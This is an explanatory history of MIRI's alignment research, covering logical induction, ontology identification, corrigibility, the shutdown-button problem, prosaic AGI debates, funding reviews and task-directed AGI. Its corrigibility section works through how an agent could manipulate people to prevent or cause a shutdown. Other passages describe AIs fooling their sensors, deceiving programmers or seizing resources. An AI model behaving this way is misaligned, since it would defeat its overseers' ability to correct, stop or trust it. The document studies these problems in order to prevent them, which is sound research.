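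Researchers also cannot direct a logical inductor to think about a particular question. It finds patterns by trying every efficient strategy in turn, and it has no guaranteed way to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, which a theory of decisions seemed to need. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, still called it a "partial solution". Logical induction was a theoretical advance because one criterion implied many properties that researchers had wanted separately. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that it would eventually inspire practical methods, as an earlier ideal predictor that nobody could run had done for machine learning.

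### An AI told to make diamond

An agent that reasons well still needs a goal, and the goal has to refer to something in the world. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a simplified version of this problem, which is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large but finite computer. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms), so the programmer doesn't have to define something like happiness or justice.

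AIXI can't pursue this goal. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict what its camera will show. A successful one may contain a description of the world, but there is no general way to find the diamonds in it. The designers could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds, but then it could just put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

The designers might instead limit the AI to hypotheses they can read. The article *Ontology identification* works through an example in which the designers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They allow only hypotheses about worlds made of indivisible atoms, in which carbon is type 6, and tell the AI to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others. Then the AI's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly. The simplest one that still fits the evidence is a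 world of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI's goal now refers only to diamond in the imagined world around that computer, and it is hard to predict what the AI would do in the real one.

A sensible AI would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and keep making diamond. Nobody had a candidate formula for this step. The step can also involve a judgement about what matters. For instance, once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. People face a similar question about how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds share some parts with human minds. The AI could ask its programmers, unless its definition of a programmer also depends on the old physics.

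One suggestion was to write hypotheses in a language of causes and categories, so that the best explanation of the world would already include diamond as a category. Nobody had such a language, so work on this problem had produced neither a theorem nor a program, even one for a computer of unlimited size.

The change of physics is deliberately unrealistic. A practical AI would describe the world at several levels, reasoning about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry. But having several levels makes the problem more pressing, because such an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered new physics.

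### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

If an AI's goal may be wrong, people need to be able to change it or switch the AI off. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent this, since it will usually achieve less once it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and makes sure any agents it builds are corrigible too.

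Yudkowsky's 2001 design gave the AI an uncertain goal and had it treat the programmers' corrections as evidence. Soares and colleagues thought this was not enough, because the programmers might also be wrong about how the AI should learn its goal. For example, they might tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI would then try to learn which drugs satisfy people most, and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception, because the AI would look for deceptions that the programmers' definition missed. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

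They studied a simple case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One function, *U*_N, scores its normal work, and another, *U*_S, rewards it for shutting down after a press. To take invented numbers, suppose normal work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. By manipulating them, the agent can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but its work is then worth only 95. Its expected score depends on the reward for shutting down:

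| Reward for shutting down | No manipulation | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The agent tries to prevent a press if the reward is 20, and tries to cause one, perhaps by frightening people, if it is 200. Only the middle row gives it no reason to do either, and that balance is easily upset. For example, winning the lottery would make the agent's normal work worth more, so it would want to stay on.

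Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI might just take control of the detonator, unless it didn't care whether the explosives went off. In the 2015 version of this idea, the agent adds a correction to *U*_S for each first action *a* that it considers:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*],

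where E means the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels what it expects to get from *U*_S after a press. Whether or not people press the button, the agent then expects E[*U*_N | no press, *a*].

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when people press the button, and that it won't sacrifice any value in its normal work to change the chance of a press. Before it sees whether they have pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues *U*_N and is certain they won't press it, and this certainty leads to two failures.

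The agent puts no value on keeping the button connected. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when people press the button would take an extra minute. The agent won't do it, even if a runaway machine is a disaster under *U*_S, because the correction makes up for the loss. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the saving and however large the loss. This is a fatal flaw for the self-improving AI that MIRI had in mind, because an AI that rewrites itself could drop its shutdown behaviour as soon as that was slightly convenient.

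The agent also tries to get the button pressed when the news is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm even though it doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to causing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

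Soares and colleagues thought a better theory of what actions cause might solve the problem with the coin, but that theory did not exist yet. They expected the neglect of successors to be harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues had also assumed that someone could define a safe shutdown, which is difficult if the AI is halfway through putting up a building. They found no function that met all their requirements, even in this three-step model.

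*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the results follow from maximising expected utility and don't depend on unusual ideas about agents. They are therefore hard to dismiss for an AI that maximises a fixed function, but they don't show that every capable AI must do so. Soares and colleagues themselves suggested that a solution might have to abandon the expected-utility framework.

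Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes building an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Goldstein argues that one objection, that the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, is not so serious. Even so, the AI could do useful work only while it could not reach its own off switch.

### Planning a Moon landing before Newton

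None of this work came close to producing a useful program. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that the aim of solving these problems was *deconfusion*, not instructions for building a safe AGI. He described deconfusion as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gave infinity as an example. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but later mathematicians worked out better concepts, and by the age of 20 he had cleared up his confusion by learning them.

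He thought people had made similar progress on AI risk. One of his examples of a confused remark from 1998 was "we could just unplug it", and the work on the shutdown button shows what is wrong with that. He was more modest about logical induction, calling it a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, but not a full answer.

Soares illustrated the aim with Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which imagines people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. They may be able to build powerful rockets, but they don't know where to point them. They can't plan a useful flight until they understand how things move through space, and MIRI thought AI safety was at that stage.

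But theory was only part of what a Moon landing required. *an extended rocket alignment analogy* lists fuel, materials that could survive the heat, and communications among the other problems, and describes many of them as at least as hard as the theory. The analogy is also imperfect because a rocket is very unlikely to reach the Moon by luck, whereas evolution produced general intelligence without any theory. Soares thought AI developers could do the same by trial and error. He thought this made the theory more urgent, because developers might end up with an AI whose goals were not the ones they had selected for, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes and they invented birth control.

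It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether deconfusion is happening. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's newer research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane".

In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, studying how to make increasingly capable learning systems act in their operators' interests.

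## 2012–2019: Deep learning succeeds and researchers argue over which AI to plan for

Steinhardt had been right about neural networks in 2013. From 2011 on, increasingly deep networks made large gains on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. By early 2016, networks could also caption pictures and play Atari games, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves.

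MIRI's researchers had mostly asked how someone should design an AGI. But if AGI came from training, nobody would design its reasoning. In May 2016 MIRI asked what would follow if AGI came from "techniques similar in character to present-day work in ML" (machine learning, the field that includes deep learning). MIRI's second agenda started from this question, and Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor planned to spend most of their time on that agenda for at least a year.

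### Eight problems for a trained AGI

The new agenda was for a pessimistic case, in which AGI might arrive soon and be no easier to understand than current networks. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined asking an AI to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve if it rented computers to look through possible remedies. They might not if it covered the land with robotic laboratories that worked faster but damaged the biosphere. Nobody knew how to write an objective that would reliably rule out the laboratories, so the agenda set out eight problems to work on:

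| Problem | What might happen without a solution |
|---|---|
| Noticing ambiguity | The AI guesses in a case that its training didn't cover, when it should ask. |
| Imitating people | It copies only the features of human work that its trainer can check. |
| Informing overseers | It writes a story that people like, and they can't tell that it is plagiarised. |
| Goals about the world | Told to put a strawberry in a room, it fools its own camera. |
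| Conservative concepts | After studying 100 burritos, it makes tiny ones because they are cheaper. |
| Limited side effects | It builds a family a house with materials from the neighbours' houses. |
| Mild optimisation | It keeps spending resources on a result that is already good enough. |
| Removing bad incentives | It resists shutdown because staying on helps with its task. |

The work on ambiguity could start from existing methods. AI researchers tell a parable in which the US army trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his laboratory, where a program sorted insects by the size of the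 bubbles in the microscope slides.

A technique called active learning could have caught the mistake. The program keeps every rule that fits its examples, so it would keep both "sunshine means Soviet" and "this shape means Soviet". These rules give different answers for an American tank in sunshine. The program would therefore have a person label such a tank, and the label would eliminate the rule about sunshine.

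The known guarantees for this technique assume either that the possible rules are very simple or that the program meets the same mix of cases in use as in training. The Soviets could break the second assumption by disguising their tanks. Another technique is guaranteed to include the right answer among its suggestions about 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues wanted an AI that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

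They also ruled out any solution that works only because the AI isn't clever enough to get around it. A program that learns a video game by trying to raise its score may play as intended at first, then behave worse once it is good enough to find a glitch worth more points.

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning, several of which overlapped with MIRI's eight. Its six authors included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had both questioned Yudkowsky in 2013. Taylor and colleagues considered both lists valuable and said their own concentrated on topics that fewer people had explored.

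### Christiano's case for planning around current methods

Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's early theorems, was another of the six. In November 2016 he argued that safety researchers should focus above all on *prosaic AGI*, meaning AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He pointed out that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand thinking.

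His argument for concentrating on a case that might be unlikely depended on timing. He guessed that an hour of safety work matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as it does if AGI arrives later, and an early AGI is more likely to be a prosaic one. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the chance of an early arrival is 20%. If an hour of work is worth 10 in the early case and 1 in the late case, its expected value is

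0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8,

and 2 of the 2.8 come from the early case. A researcher who thinks early AGI unlikely may still do best to plan for it.

He also thought researchers could start before they knew the details of AGI's design. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method. Someone who picks one at random has a one in four chance of being right, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most four times as valuable.

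Christiano did not think prosaic AGI would be safe by default. He expected people to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. He imagined a company run by a powerful program whose reward is profit. The program might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people or extort money from them, and the company's shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the program's hardware and reward. Nobody knew how to reward a program for doing what people want rather than for achieving something easy to measure.

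Some MIRI researchers thought that making such a system safe was probably impossible. Christiano replied that this is hard to know, because it is a claim about every method anyone might think of. He was looking for a recipe that would turn any AI technique into an equally powerful safe one with little overhead. If no recipe worked for some technique, he expected a proof of that to help persuade developers to treat the technique with care. Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had borrowed in 2012, doubted that such a proof would persuade them. He thought it would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, so developers would assume that a safe version existed elsewhere.

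Christiano remained more hopeful than MIRI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he believes many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, so he is inclined to think the safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy.

### Why an opaque mind might have the wrong goal

MIRI's older agenda needed a new defence if AGI might be a trained network. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced one by Jessica Taylor, who separated the reasoning that an AI's designers understand from the reasoning that arises inside its trained parts. AlphaGo's designers understood its search through possible moves and the way it learned by playing against itself. They did not understand how its network judged a move. Taylor summarised MIRI's main worry in roughly these steps:

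1. The first AIs powerful enough to decide the world's future will be good at general planning. They will predict the consequences of their actions and choose accordingly.
2. If AI research continues as usual, nobody will know how to write such planning into the part of the AI that people understand.
3. The planning will therefore arise inside the trained parts.
4. Planning that arises in this way will come with a more or less random goal, and the AI will pursue that goal instead of its makers'.

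Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, added that developers could build a highly capable AI without understanding good planning. He wrote that he would have been less worried if he had thought otherwise. His view removed one of the older arguments for the first-principles strategy, that rivals without a theory of safety might get stuck with bad designs. People at MIRI had made that argument to Fox and Sotala in 2013.

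Taylor described several ways to respond. People could use only limited AIs and do the general planning themselves. They could hope that the part of the system they understood would keep doing most of the planning, as it did in AlphaGo. They could try to align the opaque planner, as Christiano proposed, or they could look for a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it, which was MIRI's plan. Taylor acknowledged that MIRI's choice of topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

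The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The main support for that step, which Yudkowsky repeated in a 2018 interview, was that evolution had selected people for spreading their genes without giving them that goal. Christiano answered that evolution involved no attempt to prevent this, whereas a trainer can deliberately create situations in which the intended goal and other goals lead to different behaviour, and can use an AI nearly as clever as the one in training to help inspect it. He thought this was closer to breeding animals for docility, and that there was a reasonable chance that breeders could produce docile superhumans with known methods. Neither could test his view on a trained planner at the time, and the evidence came later.

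### A funder tries to put numbers on it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge the older agenda by reviewing five recent papers and results that MIRI considered particularly good. Eight academics and four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) took part. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for proofs in HOL, which its reviewer found technically impressive.

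MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without far longer discussions, whether or not the work was good. That makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against the work, but the need for such long discussions also left outsiders with no practical way to check it. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000, partly because it distrusted its own assessment and partly because few other people had worked on the problem.

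Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on the review, published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced AI unless they had a description of its reasoning that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would describe the AI that people built.

He gave the theory perhaps a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. The theory also had few advocates in the field. For these reasons, he gave a mature version about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place.

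Dewey was about 75% confident that it was more promising to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. According to Christiano, an AI whose idea of what people want is anywhere near right will ask them before doing anything drastic, and their answers will improve the idea. Because this other research would also take place, Dewey lowered the 20% to about 10%.

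These figures are personal judgements, and Dewey noted that colleagues disagreed with some of them. He also thought that counting advocates could be misleading, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work in philosophical decision theory, where he thought it had made real progress. He still gave some weight to the AI researchers' lack of interest, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers they criticised.

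Soares called Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasons decent, but he didn't think AGI code had to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He was more concerned about early design choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. In 2013 Yudkowsky had made a much stronger claim than Soares, that failure was practically certain without something like proof.

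Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough to justify some funding, since hardly anyone else would pay for the work. Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, after an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the research had at least a small chance of being extremely valuable.

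### MIRI expects AGI sooner

MIRI's own staff were also changing their minds. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) listed several reasons to expect AGI earlier than they had thought:

- AI research was attracting more money and excitement, so more talented people would probably join it.
- Leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory now stated openly that AGI was their goal.
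- Groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best in a few months, without a large conceptual advance.

Most of this evidence is about how hard people would try to build AGI. Only AlphaGo bears on how far the methods of the time could get, and Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of the world's problems. The staff disagreed among themselves, and on average they raised the odds of earlier AGI only moderately. Together, they still gave a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by 2035.

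They concluded that an early AGI would probably come from a group that already existed, so good relations with those groups mattered more, and that it would be more likely to resemble current machine learning. Soares rated the progress he expected from public research in 2017 on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty and related work fell from 5 the year before to 2, and work on trusting a successor fell from 4 to 1. He also expected limited progress on the machine learning agenda, giving a 1 to each of the two categories that contained most of it. The scores did not cover a new line of research that MIRI planned to keep private.

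MIRI's staff said that AGI might use machine learning, contrary to the common claim that MIRI simply rejected it. The May 2016 announcement called MIRI's general agenda "agnostic" about whether AGI would resemble current systems. In a talk that year, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor called it plausible that AGI would share many qualities with them. In 2017 MIRI was hiring engineers to test safety ideas for machine learning. According to a participant in a 2018 discussion, Soares expected that a safe AGI, if anyone built one, would probably mix ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with parts that looked quite different.

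MIRI objected to relying on an opaque network for general planning. Soares wrote in 2016 that MIRI was pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new methods that had a better theoretical basis than current machine learning. He wanted these methods to be available before developers settled on a design for AGI.

### Why the leading method gets further ahead

Developers had good reasons to stay with deep learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys less than three times as much computation after three years, but about a thousand times as much after 20. Building in expert knowledge improves results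 quickly, so it looks like the better choice during a short project. Later the improvement levels off, and the added knowledge may make it harder to use the extra computation.

In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, with learning through self-play added to the search. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, programs that used statistics beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, such as search and learning, and not what people have already discovered.

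Sutton's argument is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's 2001 plan to write "three billiard balls" by hand, but a weaker one to agent foundations. Researchers in that field took as their model Shannon's description of perfect chess, which is a general method of search, the kind Sutton recommends. They hoped to find something similar for reasoning as a whole. Sutton also considers only what works best, so his examples don't show that the most effective method will be safe.

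Luck may also have played a part. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Ordinary processors run instructions one at a time and fetch data through a single channel, so they could not handle networks with many layers. Hooker dates the first form of backpropagation to 1963, earlier than Yudkowsky does, and most of the other necessary ideas existed by the end of the 1980s. Meanwhile, GOFAI had the advantage because the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog suited logic.

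The breakthrough came when researchers started using graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and which do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Success then affects which chips companies make. A new chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that already have customers. Those methods become cheaper and attract more researchers, which gives manufacturers more reason to keep designing for them. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for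 standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models.

Researchers can sometimes break out of this loop. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which helps create a market for it. But they need an algorithm first, and MIRI did not have a practical one. A logical inductor is far too slow on any chip, so unsuitable hardware was not the reason MIRI's theory produced no working AI. The loop mattered to MIRI mainly because training got cheaper every year, which raised the standard that a different kind of AI would have to meet.

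### Cyc: common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat began the large Cyc project in 1984, after his programs AM and Eurisko had each made some promising discoveries and then run out of new ones. He concluded that a program needs a vast stock of common sense before it can learn for itself, so he hired people to type it in as logical statements. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. He expected Cyc to eventually be able to read books and run experiments to learn the rest.

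In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat the champion, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), estimates that it took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build about 30 million rules, or almost $7 and about eight minutes of work per rule. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. Cyc's company survived on commercial work, but the known uses resembled what ordinary database and expert-system firms sold. The company never entered Cyc in public benchmarks, and Liu found no evidence that it was generally intelligent.

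In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus defends Lenat's aim, if not the product, arguing that machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it. Language models have since learned a great deal of common-sense knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it by hand, as Sutton's argument would predict.

The comparison with MIRI fits best for the early years. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan and Lenat's both began with hand-written concepts and depended on a later stage in which the program would form its own. Lenat did not reach that stage, and Yudkowsky never started building his program. Both men wanted a mind whose parts people could read, rejected neural networks, and worked largely outside academic AI, so few people could check their progress.

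In other ways the two projects were different. Cyc was GOFAI, which Yudkowsky had rejected from the start. In its later work, MIRI looked for general laws of reasoning rather than collecting facts, so Cyc's failure is little evidence about whether such laws exist. MIRI was also trying to make AI safe, which was not Lenat's purpose. It spent less too, with a budget of about $1.75 million for 2016, while Cyc averaged $5 million a year over four decades. Lenat had built a program that ran, while MIRI began trying to find a basis for one in 2017, in private.

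## 2017–2020: MIRI's private attempt to replace gradient descent

In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would work out what humanity wished for and act on it. By 2017 MIRI hoped for something much more modest from the first AGI. Its staff had asked how a good future was most likely to come about and worked backwards. They thought people would need a long, safe period to decide what they wanted, and that somebody would first have to end the dangerous period in which any careless developer could destroy the world with an AGI. MIRI expected this to take a powerful new technology, and thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI do a limited amount of science and engineering. MIRI called the least capable AGI that could do this safely a *minimal aligned AGI*, where "aligned" means that the system tries to do what its makers intend.

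In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* (2018), Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the phrase meant developers should make safety their top priority and give the system as few abilities as possible, since each extra ability is one more thing that can go wrong. Some readers had taken it to mean "minimally aligned", with developers doing just enough safety work before switching the system on.

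### An AGI that does one job

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the kind of system MIRI had in mind. Such a system carries out people's orders, each of which takes only a limited amount of effort to complete. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own, as an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would. Specifying "cure cancer without harming the patients" is hard, but probably easier than specifying everything people value. A task-directed AGI's operators can also answer its questions while it works, and limit its power to what the job needs. These advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But the operators control a very powerful machine for as long as they use it, and may be tempted to misuse it.

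The job also has to be important enough. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because somebody could still build a lethal AGI the next day. One candidate is to have the AI scan the brains of fifty researchers and run simulations of them at 10,000 times normal speed. The simulated researchers could then do a century of work on AI safety in less than four days. Another is to have the AI stop anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, at least for a while.

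Software such as Google Maps is safe but can't perform a pivotal act. The difficulty is finding a pivotal act that an AI could perform without most of the abilities that make an AGI dangerous. Both example acts would need extraordinary abilities, so an AI that could perform either would be "limited" only in a relative sense.

Christiano doubted that a task-directed AGI would be much safer than the systems he was working on, and thought it would be far slower. If people had to make every medium-term and long-term decision, they would soon be unable to keep up. He suggested a variation in which the AI usually predicts what its operator would say and only occasionally asks. He argued that this version could cause a catastrophe only if the original would have too, or if the AI predicted badly, and he thought even a crude understanding of people would prevent fatal mistakes of that kind.

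Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming he had already solved the hardest part. An AI that searches hard for plans people will approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them, even if it predicted their approval correctly. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to teach an AI to keep its side effects small, and to report any large ones in advance, than to teach it everything people want. Neither of them had a complete design that the other could test.

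### Why a slower system might have been enough

Yudkowsky accepted that safety would take time. In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, from February 2017, he compared a careful project with a careless one that has the same ideas and computers. He estimated that the careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project needs three years, the careful one needs at least four and a half, and if the careless one needs ten, the careful one needs at least twelve.

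He reasoned that the builders won't know which part of the system will fail, so they have to over-engineer all of it. They might have to build monitoring tools, avoid rented computers they don't trust, and wait for a person to check each major step. NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects, but at about 100 times the usual cost per line.

A careful project therefore needs a head start. In the successful outcome that MIRI described in 2017, the leading project was far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky drafted that November, adds other requirements, such as trustworthy people in charge and the ability to keep discoveries from leaking. If a project had a long lead and only one job for its AGI to do, it could accept a system that was less efficient than a neural network.

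But MIRI treated the lead as a condition for success and did not predict that anyone would have it, and it thought no existing project met all its conditions. Without a lead, the careful project in the second example finishes two years after the careless one, and a safe AGI that arrives after an unsafe one may be no use. Efficiency therefore matters a great deal in a close race, even for an AI that has only one job, because a method that needs ten times as much computation puts the careful project further behind. The project could then only hope to persuade the leading developers to adopt its safer method, and they would have little reason to do so if it made their systems much worse.

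MIRI aimed to help future developers choose AGI designs that they could understand and align, and did not say that it would build the AGI itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky had described its mission as "just go do it", but Bensinger wrote in 2018 that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". People still argue about what MIRI intended. In *What about the "Task AGI" and "pivotal act" stuff?*, one participant sees little evidence that MIRI planned to build an AGI and take over the world with it. Another answers that MIRI at least advised people to think seriously about using an aligned AI to do that.

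### The search for a replacement

MIRI's second public agenda, on machine learning, did not last long. Its researchers left for other projects in 2017, and MIRI (2018) reported that the agenda's problems had so far seemed less tractable than the others. A new programme grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and became MIRI's largest effort. Fallenstein had begun an earlier version around 2015. Soares described three themes of the new programme in November 2018.

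The first was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Gradient descent, which optimises a network's weights, works for almost any purpose because it needs only a measure of error and its slope. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct.

The second theme was to find parts of thinking that are transparent "as cognition", meaning that each step makes sense as a step of thought and not only as arithmetic. MIRI wanted to do this without returning to GOFAI.

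The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet tested in software. Soares hoped the research would shed light on questions such as whether there is a way, without loopholes, to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. For example, limiting a program to considering a thousand plans won't achieve much if one of those plans is to start a second program that considers a billion.

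Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. He said its new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats from other pictures "anytime soon". He expected most outsiders to find the work academically interesting at best.

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that gives every expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and rejects a program if the types don't fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind such languages, allows much more informative types. For example, a type can specify that joining a list of *m* items to a list of *n* items gives a list of *m* + *n* items. If a mistake in the code loses an item, the program fails the check before anyone runs it, and the check covers lists of every length. Soares liked the clear feedback this gave researchers, who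 could ask "did my code type-check?"

This is safety by construction on a small scale, but nobody knew how to write "does what its makers intend" as a type.

MIRI never published the technical content of the programme, so outsiders could only guess at it. When Bensinger (2018) posted the update for discussion as *On MIRI's new research directions*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that any program that recognises cats will be very complicated, however it is made. Steiner guessed that the complexity might be easier to follow if it were divided into units small enough for a person to grasp, with few connections between them.

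Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, it means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common. Gradient descent is optimization in the first sense, while the danger MIRI feared came from the second. A more transparent replacement for gradient descent would therefore not automatically produce an agent with a transparent goal. MIRI may have had an answer, but it is not in the public description.

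### Why MIRI kept the work private

MIRI had been publishing less of its research since early 2017. In the November 2018 update, it announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them.

One reason was that a theory of safe optimisation might also help people build more powerful unsafe AI. Soares thought the theory might instead be like interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Or it might be like probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a picture but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which kind of idea they have, and the consequences may take years to appear.

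MIRI's researchers also said that this worry was affecting their thinking, and that they shied away from new ideas because they had not yet considered whether they might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea first and consider its risks later. These reports are evidence that the researchers felt less inhibited, but not that they made more discoveries.

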